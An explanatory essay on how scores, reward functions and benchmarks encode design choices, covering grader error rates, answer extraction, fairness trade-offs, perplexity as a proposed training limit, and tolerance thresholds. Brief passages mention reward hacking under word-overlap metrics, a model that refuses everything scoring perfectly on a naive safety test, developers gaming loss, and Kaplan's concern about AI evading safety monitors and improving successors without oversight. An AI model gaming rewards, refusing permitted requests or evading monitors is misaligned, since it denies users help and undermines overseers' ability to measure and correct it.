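# How reward functions and evaluation metrics encode design choices, and what they fail to measure

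## What a score is and the decisions inside it

In artificial intelligence, a score is a number that somebody assigns to a system's output or behaviour, such as the share of exam questions a chatbot gets right or the points a game-playing program collects. Developers use scores to train systems. They, their customers and increasingly regulators also use scores to judge the finished systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that several provisions of the EU's AI Act rely on benchmark results, including the provision for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

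A score is useful because it stands for something harder to measure. For example, nobody can directly measure a model's skill at arithmetic, which is the target property, so people measure a proxy, such as the number of right answers on a fixed set of problems. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how far the proxy supports claims about the target property.

### Metrics and reward functions

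A metric is a rule that turns a system's outputs into a score for evaluating it. A benchmark, in the definition Eriksson and colleagues use, combines test data with a metric, and a research community typically picks it as a shared basis for comparing models. A reward function also turns behaviour into a number, but a training procedure then changes the system so that the number rises. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning, and it relies on the user to define the reward, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field.

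Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the formal version. A policy, written π, is a system's way of choosing actions. Each step earns a reward R(s, a, s′), which depends on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. The sum of the rewards over one episode is the return:

G = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}, s_T)

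The expected return, J(π) = E[G], ranks policies. Utility theorists call the return G utility, and control engineers flip its sign and call it cost. Changing the definition of J usually changes both the ranking and the behaviour an algorithm learns by optimising J.

In the simple case of a model answering a maths problem, the reward is zero while the model is writing, then 1 or 0 once the answer is in. The return is therefore also 1 or 0, and its average over many problems is the share of problems passed, which is the accuracy figure on a benchmark. The same few lines of code can score answers for both training and evaluation. A grader is whatever applies the rule to an output, whether an answer key, a suite of software tests, a person or another model. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service the company is now retiring, describes largely the same set of graders for evaluation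 and training.

A reward changes the model through training, while an evaluation leaves it unchanged. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a common training method, group relative policy optimisation, in which the model writes several answers to one problem and the procedure compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the grader passes two of eight answers, giving them 1 and the rest 0. The average is 0.25, so the passes score +0.75 relative to it and the failures −0.25, before the method divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes text like the two passes more likely and text like the six failures less likely. If one of the six was right but in a format the grader could not parse, training makes that answer less likely along with the real mistakes.

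### One word problem, from question to score

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems. In one of them, Mrs. Lim got 68 gallons of milk from her cows yesterday morning, 82 gallons yesterday evening, and 18 gallons fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. The task is to find her revenue. She got 50 gallons this morning, which brings the total to 200. She sold 176 gallons, so the answer is $616.

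Between a model's reply and its score lie at least six decisions.

The first decision in designing a score is which property it should measure. Cobbe and colleagues wanted to probe multi-step mathematical reasoning, but their check covers only the final number, so a reply that reaches the correct total of 616 through two errors that cancel out gets full marks. That grade is a mistake if the score is meant to measure sound reasoning, but not if it is meant to measure correct totals.

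A score also depends on the task, which is the question together with the conditions under which the model answers it. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, gave their models a calculator. Such conditions are part of the harness, the software around the model during a test, and even minor ones can change a score greatly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one model on GSM8K and varied only the maximum length of a reply. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. The shorter cap had cut off every reply, nearly always before the answer.

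The designer of a score also decides which outputs are admissible. *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* (2026) describes how GSM8K's official scoring code searches for four hash signs and a space, followed by digits, decimal points or commas. The code then removes the commas and compares what remains with the reference. "Answer: 616" fails because it lacks the marker, and "#### $616" fails because of the dollar sign. An abstention such as "I don't know" gets zero, the same as a wrong answer. The designer also decides how many attempts to count. Cobbe and colleagues report results for one guess per problem and, separately, for at least one success in a hundred guesses.

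Tolerance is how far an answer may depart from the reference and still pass. The official code compares strings of characters, so it has no tolerance for different ways of writing the same number. If the reference is 616, both "#### 616.00" and "#### 616." with a full stop fail. A numerical comparison would pass both. A comparison that allowed a dollar either way would also pass 615.50, which is accurate enough for a farm's yearly forecast but not for a shop's till.

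The grader in this case is a short program plus an answer key written by people. After quality control, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained errors serious enough to break them. As Xin observes in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), even a grader this small extracts a piece of text from the reply, normalises it and compares it with the reference, and each step is a design decision.

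The last decision is how to combine results into one score. GSM8K's usual score is a plain average, so every problem counts equally. If a system attempts each problem several times, the attempts also need to be combined. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of its tries. Its chance of succeeding on all of three tries is about 42%, its chance of succeeding on at least one is about 98%, and either figure accurately describes the system.

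Changing one of these decisions can move a score by more than 35 percentage points, even when the others stay fixed. Verma scored the same replies to GSM8K several times, changing only the extraction rule. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.37%, taking the number after the marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

### False accepts, false rejects and the observed pass rate

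A grader makes a false accept when it passes an output that lacks the target property, and a false reject when it fails an output that has it. Rejecting "#### $616" is a false reject. Anthropic reports another case that is arguably a false reject. In a simulated customer-service test, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked this as a failure.

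The two error rates link the score people see to the one they want. Let q be the share of outputs that are truly good. Let a be the false-accept rate, the share of bad outputs that the grader passes, and b the false-reject rate, the share of good outputs that it fails. The grader passes a fraction 1 − b of the good outputs and a fraction a of the rest, so the observed pass rate p is

p = (1 − b)q + a(1 − q) = a + (1 − a − b)q

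If 600 of 1,000 outputs are good, a grader that passes 30% of bad outputs (a = 0.3) and fails 10% of good ones (b = 0.1) will pass 540 good outputs and 120 bad ones. The resulting score is 66%, although 60% of the outputs are good.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same pair of error rates to show that the bias changes sign. The observed rate p equals the true rate q only when q = a/(a + b), here 75%. Systems below that rate look better than they are, because they produce more bad outputs for the grader to pass by mistake, and systems above it look worse. If a and b are known, the true rate is q = (p − a)/(1 − a − b), a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The hard part is finding a and b, which requires a sample of outputs labelled by hand.

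Gupta and Joshi give the same relation for rewards, and they report measured error rates for two graders on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker made no false accepts and 10.4% false rejects. A language model acting as grader made 33.6% false accepts and 16.2% false rejects. The formula then gives these observed pass rates:

| True share of good outputs | Rule-based checker | Model as grader |
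|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| 60% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| 95% | 85.1% | 81.3% |

The factor 1 − a − b also shrinks differences between scores. A system that improves from 60% to 80% gains 17.9 points under the checker and only 10 under the model. When the factor is zero, the score carries no information about quality, and when it is negative, worse systems rank higher.

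All of this assumes that a and b are the same for every system under comparison, and often they aren't. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The original model correctly answered a question about a runner's speed, ending its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model gave the same answer but wrote the letter B inside a formatting command that draws a box, where many graders search for the answer. Over 500 science questions, a grader that searched only the box measured a gain of 30.6 points from training, while one that also accepted an answer stated in the text measured 9.8 points on the same replies. Training had raised q somewhat and cut b a great deal, and the box-only score mixed the two. Across four pairs of mid-sized models, Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside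 mathematics to format. In a larger pair, trained by another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

### Why the decisions drop out of sight

A published result such as "93.18% on GSM8K" depends on the length cap, the extraction rule, the tolerance and the number of attempts, but readers cannot recover any of these from the figure. Verma proposes reporting a result as a sentence that names the model, the measurement path and the workload. Researchers seldom do this. Verma cites a survey of 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named the software that ran the model. In the same survey, changing only that software moved one model's GSM8K accuracy by as much as 16.6 points.

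Graders also disagree about which answers are correct. Xin tested four widely used answer-checking set-ups on correct answers, rewritten only in forms that each set-up claims to handle. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two of the set-ups were configurations of the same software library, yet they disagreed on half the answer pairs. Papers almost never state which configuration they used. Most teams probably never chose one and used the defaults of an existing evaluation harness.

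The rule used to extract an answer from a model's reply can reverse a finding. *vSkipper* (2026), a study of faster ways to run models, applied two stock extraction rules for GSM8K to the same modified model. One rule put the effect of the modification at −5.53 percentage points and the other at +5.31. The modified model sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, and the rule that takes the last number in a reply extracted 95. The stricter rule marked the unmodified model wrong for answers such as "#### $21".

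### Two research fields, one problem

A reward model learns from human or AI judgements to predict a score, which then serves as the reward. An automatic metric for text also scores the quality of an output. People who build rewards and people who build metrics could therefore warn each other about pitfalls in scoring, but they mostly don't, according to *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025). Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other, while nearly 40% of citations in reward-model papers went to other work on reward models. Sorting papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts is imprecise, but the gap is wide enough that some misclassified papers wouldn't close it.

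Researchers in both fields have found that learned graders reward surface features. Gehrmann lists several such biases: graders favour long answers, a confident tone and style over content, and their verdicts depend on the order in which answers appear. Years before reward models became standard, researchers had already seen a form of reward hacking when they trained translation and summarisation systems on metrics that count overlapping words. The systems produced disfluent text with excellent scores.

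Gehrmann also tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that human raters preferred. CometKiwi beat GPT-4o by 86% to 80% on English into Chinese and nearly tied with the best model on English into German. It lost clearly on translations into English, by 59% to 77% from Chinese and 59% to 71% from German. These results reflect worse on the benchmark than on the metric, because the benchmark's creators had called for more sophisticated methods without testing any existing translation metric.

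Gehrmann exempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, arguing that grading them is largely string matching and needs nothing so complex. That exemption looks too broad. Only one of Xin's four grading set-ups was a plain string matcher. Two others used a library built to parse mathematical expressions, in different configurations, and both rejected a correct fraction because a full stop followed it.

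Still, Gehrmann argues against merging the fields. Metrics and reward models should share methods, but one cannot replace the other, because a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Lyu's runner shows why this matters in practice. A team that rewarded boxed answers in training and then evaluated with a grader that accepts only boxed answers would see a gain of 30.6 points, and could not tell that 20.8 of them came from boxing the answers.

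## Stating what the score should stand for

People who build a score usually start from a word such as "reasoning", "safety" or "fairness", and then have to decide what counts as an instance of it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits this work into choosing a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is exact match.

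Each of these choices narrows what the word means, and some of them depend on values. A developer might define "safety" as refusing harmful requests, write 500 such requests and count the refusals. A model that refuses everything, including a question about the safe dose of paracetamol, would then score 100%. The developer can add harmless requests and deduct points for refusing them, but somebody must decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and collecting more data won't settle that.

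A choice that looks technical can also involve a value judgement. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a tool that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need and used predicted health spending as a proxy. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the tool ranked Black patients as less needy. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

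Jacobs and Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), argue that many of the harms blamed on unfair algorithms come from this kind of mismatch between a target property and its measurement. They also call fairness an essentially contested concept, meaning that people who disagree about it often hold different values and would still disagree if they had perfect data. A builder can still choose one definition and state it, so others know which definition they are disagreeing with.

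### Four tests of construct validity

Psychologists devised construct validity for traits such as personality and test it in several ways, four of which matter most for AI scores.

A benchmark has content validity if its tasks represent all the important aspects of the property it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on them therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers, which language models have struggled with.

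A test has convergent validity if systems that do well on it also do well on other tests of the same property. It has discriminant validity if its scores don't correlate too strongly with scores on tests of other properties. If a test of common-sense reasoning correlated strongly with other reasoning tests but just as strongly with a trivia quiz, it would have convergent validity but not discriminant validity, and its builder should suspect that it largely measures knowledge.

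Predictive validity is how well a test's scores predict performance outside the test. A mathematics benchmark has it if, for example, models with higher scores later make fewer mistakes on tax returns. Customers probably care about this kind of validity most, but checking it takes a lot of work because somebody has to measure how the systems perform in use.

### What benchmark builders actually do

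Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark builders state what their scores should stand for. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for language model benchmarks and ended with 445 papers, which 29 expert reviewers coded. The papers run only to 2024, and the search would have missed companies' private tests.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a definition that was both stated and widely agreed on. Benchmarks of alignment (whether a system behaves as people intend) often had contested targets, such as "harmlessness".

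Exact matching was the most common metric, used in 81.3% of the benchmarks and used alone in 40.7%. It suits arithmetic well, but to use it for harmlessness, a builder must first write questions that each have one right answer. Those answers depend on a disputed definition of harmlessness, and few readers will look at the answer key.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will score between about 76.5% and 83.5% on 95 out of 100 fresh sets of 500 questions, so a one-point lead can easily be luck.

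Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About a third (35.2%) compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which can provide the data for a convergent test, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Convenience also influenced the choice of questions, with 12.3% of the benchmarks relying entirely on data that was already available and another 27.0% relying on it in part.

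These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. Whether a definition counts as contested is also partly a matter of opinion. But coding errors can't explain a shortage of statistical tests this large.

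The paper ends with eight recommendations, each with a checklist. The first is to define the phenomenon precisely and operationally, name the aspects the definition leaves out, and measure any sub-abilities separately. Where there is no consensus on a definition, it helps to say what the phenomenon is not, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. The next recommendation is to measure only the phenomenon. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, models had to reply in a structured format such as JSON, which can be difficult. Bean and colleagues advise testing that skill separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting failure isn't counted as a reasoning failure. They also recommend that benchmark builders sample questions from a defined range of tasks and report how any reused dataset differs from its original.

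A builder could complete this checklist and still have a poor test, because a precise definition can describe the wrong thing. But the checklist lets outsiders see which definition the builder chose and argue with it.

### Separating a capability from the quirks of a test

Convergent and discriminant validity depend on how many scores relate to one another, and statisticians have models for this. A latent factor model, the standard tool in psychology, treats each score as the product of a hidden ability plus an error that belongs to the particular test:

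score of system i on test j = (weight of test j × ability of system i) + error

Suppose a model scores 62% and 60% on two arithmetic tests and 85% on a third, while each of the other models scores about the same on all three. The estimate of its ability will stay closer to the first two scores, and much of the surplus on the third will go into the error term. Evaluators can then check whether the third test's questions leaked into the training data.

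*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that this tool gives misleading results for language models. Large models beat small ones at almost everything, so the strongest common factor is a stand-in for size, the number of adjustable values in the network. A researcher who labels that factor "reasoning" has measured size. Scaling laws, a rival approach from computer science, predict performance from size but ignore measurement error, so the quirks of individual benchmarks affect the ability estimates.

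Kearns combines the two in a "structured capabilities" model. Size helps determine a system's abilities, abilities determine its scores, and error enters only at the last step. Kearns fitted all three models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark scores. The combined model fitted better than the latent factor model on measures that favour simpler explanations, and the dominant factor that stood in for size disappeared. The combined model also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than the scaling-law model.

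This kind of modelling can remove errors that differ from test to test, but not errors that tests share. Kearns hopes that having many benchmarks for mathematical reasoning will improve the estimate through the law of large numbers, but this works only if the benchmarks' errors are independent, and they often aren't. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from existing ones, so a wrong answer key can spread. And if every mathematics test is scored by extracting the answer from a box, the estimate of mathematical ability will partly reflect the habit of boxing answers.

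### Fairness, where reasonable definitions collide

A builder can at least hope that several good measures of reasoning will agree. Fairness is harder because some of its most natural measures are mathematically incompatible.

Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants who are likely to reoffend. Groups A and B have 1,200 defendants each. In group A, 600 reoffend, a base rate of 0.5. In group B, 360 do, a base rate of 0.3. The designers want the tool to be equally trustworthy for both groups, so they require equal precision, meaning that 60% of the people it flags in each group should reoffend. They also require an equal miss rate, with the tool missing 30% of reoffenders in each group.

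In group A, the tool catches 70% of 600 reoffenders, which is 420 people. For these to make up 60% of everyone it flags, it must flag 700 people. The other 280 are wrongly flagged, which is 47% of the 600 people in group A who won't reoffend. In group B, the tool catches 252 reoffenders and flags 420 people in all. The other 168 are wrongly flagged, which is 20% of the 840 people in group B who won't reoffend.

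So an innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to get a flag, even though the designers treated the groups identically on both of their measures. The general rule comes from Alexandra Chouldechova, who published it in 2017. With base rate r, precision v and miss rate m, the false-positive rate f is

f = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same for both groups and r differs, f must differ, unless the tool makes no false alarms at all or catches nobody. A designer can equalise any two of the three rates and has to accept a gap in the third. Each row of this table keeps the two base rates from the example:

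| Rates made equal | Precision (A / B) | Miss rate (A / B) | False-positive rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 60% / 60% | 30% / 30% | 47% / 20% |
| Miss rate and false-positive rate | 78% / 60% | 30% / 30% | 20% / 20% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 60% / 60% | 70% / 30% | 20% / 20% |

In the first row, the burden falls on people in group A who would not have reoffended. In the second, a flag is wrong 40% of the time for someone in group B and 22% of the time for someone in group A. In the third, the tool misses most of the reoffenders in group A, and the harm falls on their future victims. The formula shows only which combinations are mathematically possible. The data determine whether anyone can build a tool that achieves a given row.

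A dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, took this form. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against about 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that, among people rated high-risk, the ratings were about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending differed between the groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for tools that give a probability instead of a flag. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, such a tool can't meet three conditions at once: its probabilities mean the same thing in every group, reoffenders get the same average score in every group, and so do people who don't reoffend.

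Choosing a fairness metric therefore means choosing whose errors matter most, and a metric's name rarely makes that clear. The base rates also need scrutiny, because courts record arrests and convictions, not offences. If the police arrest members of group A more often for the same conduct, part of the difference between 0.5 and 0.3 is measurement error, and the designer has to deal with it before choosing a row.

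### When a ranking is enough

A score can be useful even if nobody has defined and validated its target property. Benchmarks drove progress in machine learning despite their well-known faults. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has studied why, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

Benchmarks with inaccurate scores can still be useful, probably because researchers mostly use them to compare methods, and a ranking can be correct even when errors make the absolute scores unreliable. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a good example. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on it and set off the deep-learning boom. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by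 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. In 2024 Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset of the same scale but as different from ImageNet as they could make it. Well-known network designs trained from scratch on ImageNot ranked as they had on ImageNet.

The formula for the observed pass rate explains how this can happen. The better system still scores higher if the grader passes correct answers more often than wrong ones and its error rates are the same for every system. Lyu's boxed answers broke the condition of equal error rates. Differences in training data can break it too, because some language models have in effect practised for the test. Hardt, with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner (2024), gave older and newer models the same practice material before testing them, and the newer models' advantage over older ones trained with similar amounts of computation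 largely vanished. Equal practice is a sensible remedy, but outsiders can't apply it to a model that a company keeps closed.

The other requirement is that the decision is a choice between systems. A research group can use a ranking to pick a network design, but a hospital can't use one to decide whether to adopt any diagnostic tool at all, because the best of five tools may still miss too many tumours. Hardt's position is therefore strong for research and much weaker for approval, regulation and anything else with a pass mark. A limit on how capable AI may become also depends on a threshold, though one that systems must stay below, and frontier AI companies are now arguing over where to set it.

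### Perplexity as a speed limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing AI developers and informing shared safety standards. Perplexity comes from pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, where the model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text.

A model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p over the tokens in a text it has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and, with natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower values mean better prediction.

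This score needs no answer key or grader, so it avoids grader errors. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki also has a theory of why it should stand for something important. A good predictor of text is equivalent to a good compressor of it, and in his view most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training such a compressor.

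In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal's central passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone.

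Davidmanheim's objection, which is about units, is easier to answer than some of the others. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −log p of 900. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,300 gets 0.69 and appears far closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are right, because dividing by words or characters instead of tokens removes the difference.

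Another objection concerns content validity. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's published curve shows prediction of held-out code, and recent models train more heavily on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov computed perplexity for 19 models with public weights on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. The choice of text made little difference to the results.

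Predictive validity is a bigger problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. A limit at 0.70 is therefore only as reliable as the guess about which capabilities appear beyond it. Pachocki concedes much of this point when he admits that he doesn't know, although he uses that uncertainty as a reason for caution.

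In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn to solve science problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan compared for four OpenAI models. The capability scores among them come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

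| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss differ by 22 points. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. So perplexity does not even rank models correctly once their later training differs, and it fails both Hardt's test and the stricter one.

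Ivanov estimated how much capabilities would still improve under a cap on perplexity. Among the 19 open models, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. That would still be a substantial slowdown, so perplexity looks useful as a partial measure.

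A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), summarises Kaplan's other two objections, which concern what companies would do once the limit existed. Developers could, at almost no cost, change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. In an extreme example from Ivanov's footnote, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, no matter how capable it is. Companies could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of behaviour that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

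Kaplan's comparison has its own weakness in treating the capability index as the standard. The index is built from benchmarks, which have the problems Bean and colleagues found, and it may favour the kinds of checkable task that reinforcement learning improves most. GPT-4.5 might have strengths that the index misses. But a 22-point spread at the same loss is hard to attribute to the index alone.

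Pachocki did not ask for a limit on perplexity alone either. The two scientists differ mainly over which property a limit should track. Pachocki wants to track general intelligence, which he thinks grows mainly through better compression. Kaplan says he wants to avoid AI systems improving their successors without human oversight. According to Faisal, he would therefore track the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closest to what Kaplan fears, but it must be defined before anyone can limit it. It could be measured by the share of code that AI writes, the number of experiments a team runs in a month, or the months saved on the next model, and a company could be over the limit on one measure and well under it on another.

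## Setting the tolerance: how close is close enough

After deciding what a score should represent, the designer must decide how far off an answer can be and still count as correct. A wider tolerance rejects fewer correct answers but accepts more wrong ones, so the right width depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Numeric margins

Tests of chart reading usually allow a 5% error. *ChartAgent* (2025), which presents a system for answering questions about charts, lists ChartQA, PlotQA and several other well-known datasets and models that follow this rule. With y for the reference and ŷ for the answer, the grader accepts if

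|y − ŷ| / |y| ≤ 0.05

The 5% rule works badly when the answer is a year. If a chart shows that sales peaked in 2020, the rule allows an error of 101 years, so a model that answers 1920 gets full marks. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that the rule also treats 1995 and 2008 as equal. Its benchmark labels every question as strict or flexible. Values printed on the chart get no tolerance, and values that a reader must estimate from the height of a bar get 5%. *ChartQAPro* (2025) more simply requires an exact match for years and keeps the 5% tolerance for other numbers. Neither remedy changed the older datasets, and *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (September 2026) still applied the 5% formula to ChartQA.

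A percentage margin depends on where the scale starts, and years are only the most visible case. A 5% margin on 20 °C is one degree, but the same temperature is 293 kelvin, and 5% of that is almost 15 degrees. A percentage margin also suits chart reading poorly. On an axis from 0 to 100 without printed values, a careful person can read any bar to within about one unit. The 5% rule allows a generous 4.5 units for a bar of height 90, but only 0.1 for a bar of height 2, which nobody could achieve by eye. A margin set as a share of the axis would fit the task better.

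*ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for turning documents into structured data, allows an error of only 1% on charts with printed values. It calculates the 1% from the larger of the answer and the reference, so swapping the two never changes the result. It also grades mistakes by severity. For example, reading 412.5 as 512.5 on a bar chart is a critical error and lowers the page's score to 87.5.

A strict pass mark treats a rounding error and a dangerous error alike. *WirelessBench* (2026) tests models on wireless network engineering, where a wrong unit can be dangerous. It scores the same answers with a graded tolerance and then with a near-exact rule that allows 0.1% error. Under the stricter rule, GPT-4o fell from 68.00% to 51.82% because many of its numbers were close but not exact. The benchmark's reference system, which checks its arithmetic with tools, fell only from 84.64% to 79.05%.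 The gap between the two grew from about 17 points to 27, and much of that growth came from small imprecisions that an engineer might not mind.

However, the order of the two systems stayed the same. ChartAgent also rescored the ten best systems in its comparison at several tolerances, and its own system came first every time. The choice of tolerance therefore matters less for a team that only needs a ranking.

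### Overlap thresholds

A model that has to find an object in a picture draws a box around it, and the grader compares that box with one drawn by a person. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Suppose the model's box is the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far to the right. Measured in box areas, the two boxes share 0.75 and together cover 1.25, so the overlap is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. That passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.75. In general, a sideways shift of s box-widths gives an overlap of (1 − s)/(1 + s). A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows a shift of up to a third of the width, and a threshold of 0.75 allows up to a seventh. Diagonal shifts reduce the overlap more. A box that is off by a quarter of its width sideways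 and a quarter of its height upwards scores 0.39 and fails at both thresholds.

COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, averages results over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. The quarter-shifted box passes the lowest three. Averaging rewards precise boxes, but it doesn't account for whether a box is too small or too large. A box that covers exactly half of a tumour scores 0.5, and so does a box that contains the whole tumour plus an equal area of healthy tissue, though a surgeon would much prefer the larger box.

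### Exact match and partial credit

Exact match has no tolerance. It suits short answers with one correct form, and a builder can loosen it by listing several accepted answers, such as synonyms. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that compiling these lists makes data collection more work. The alternative, partial credit, is far less common. Bean and colleagues found that 20.9% of benchmarks used some soft matching and only 0.9% relied on it alone.

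Exact match becomes harsher as answers get longer. If a model gets each token right with probability a, independently of the others, it gets all ten tokens of an answer right with probability a¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully right | Average number of tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 7 |
| 80% | 11% | 8 |
| 90% | 35% | 9 |
| 95% | 60% | 9.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.9 |

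Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% barely changes the middle column, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 55 points. Real errors tend to cluster, so real scores would be somewhat higher, but the curve bends the same way.

The choice of tolerance matters for the claim that large language models acquire some abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. Sudden abilities would be a safety problem, because tests on today's models would give no warning of what the next one can do.

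Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the metric. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and an all-or-nothing score for multiple choice. When they rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by how many tokens of the answer were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model at the top of the table above, with 50% accuracy per token, will most likely score exactly zero on a hundred questions, and an evaluator could easily conclude that it has no ability.

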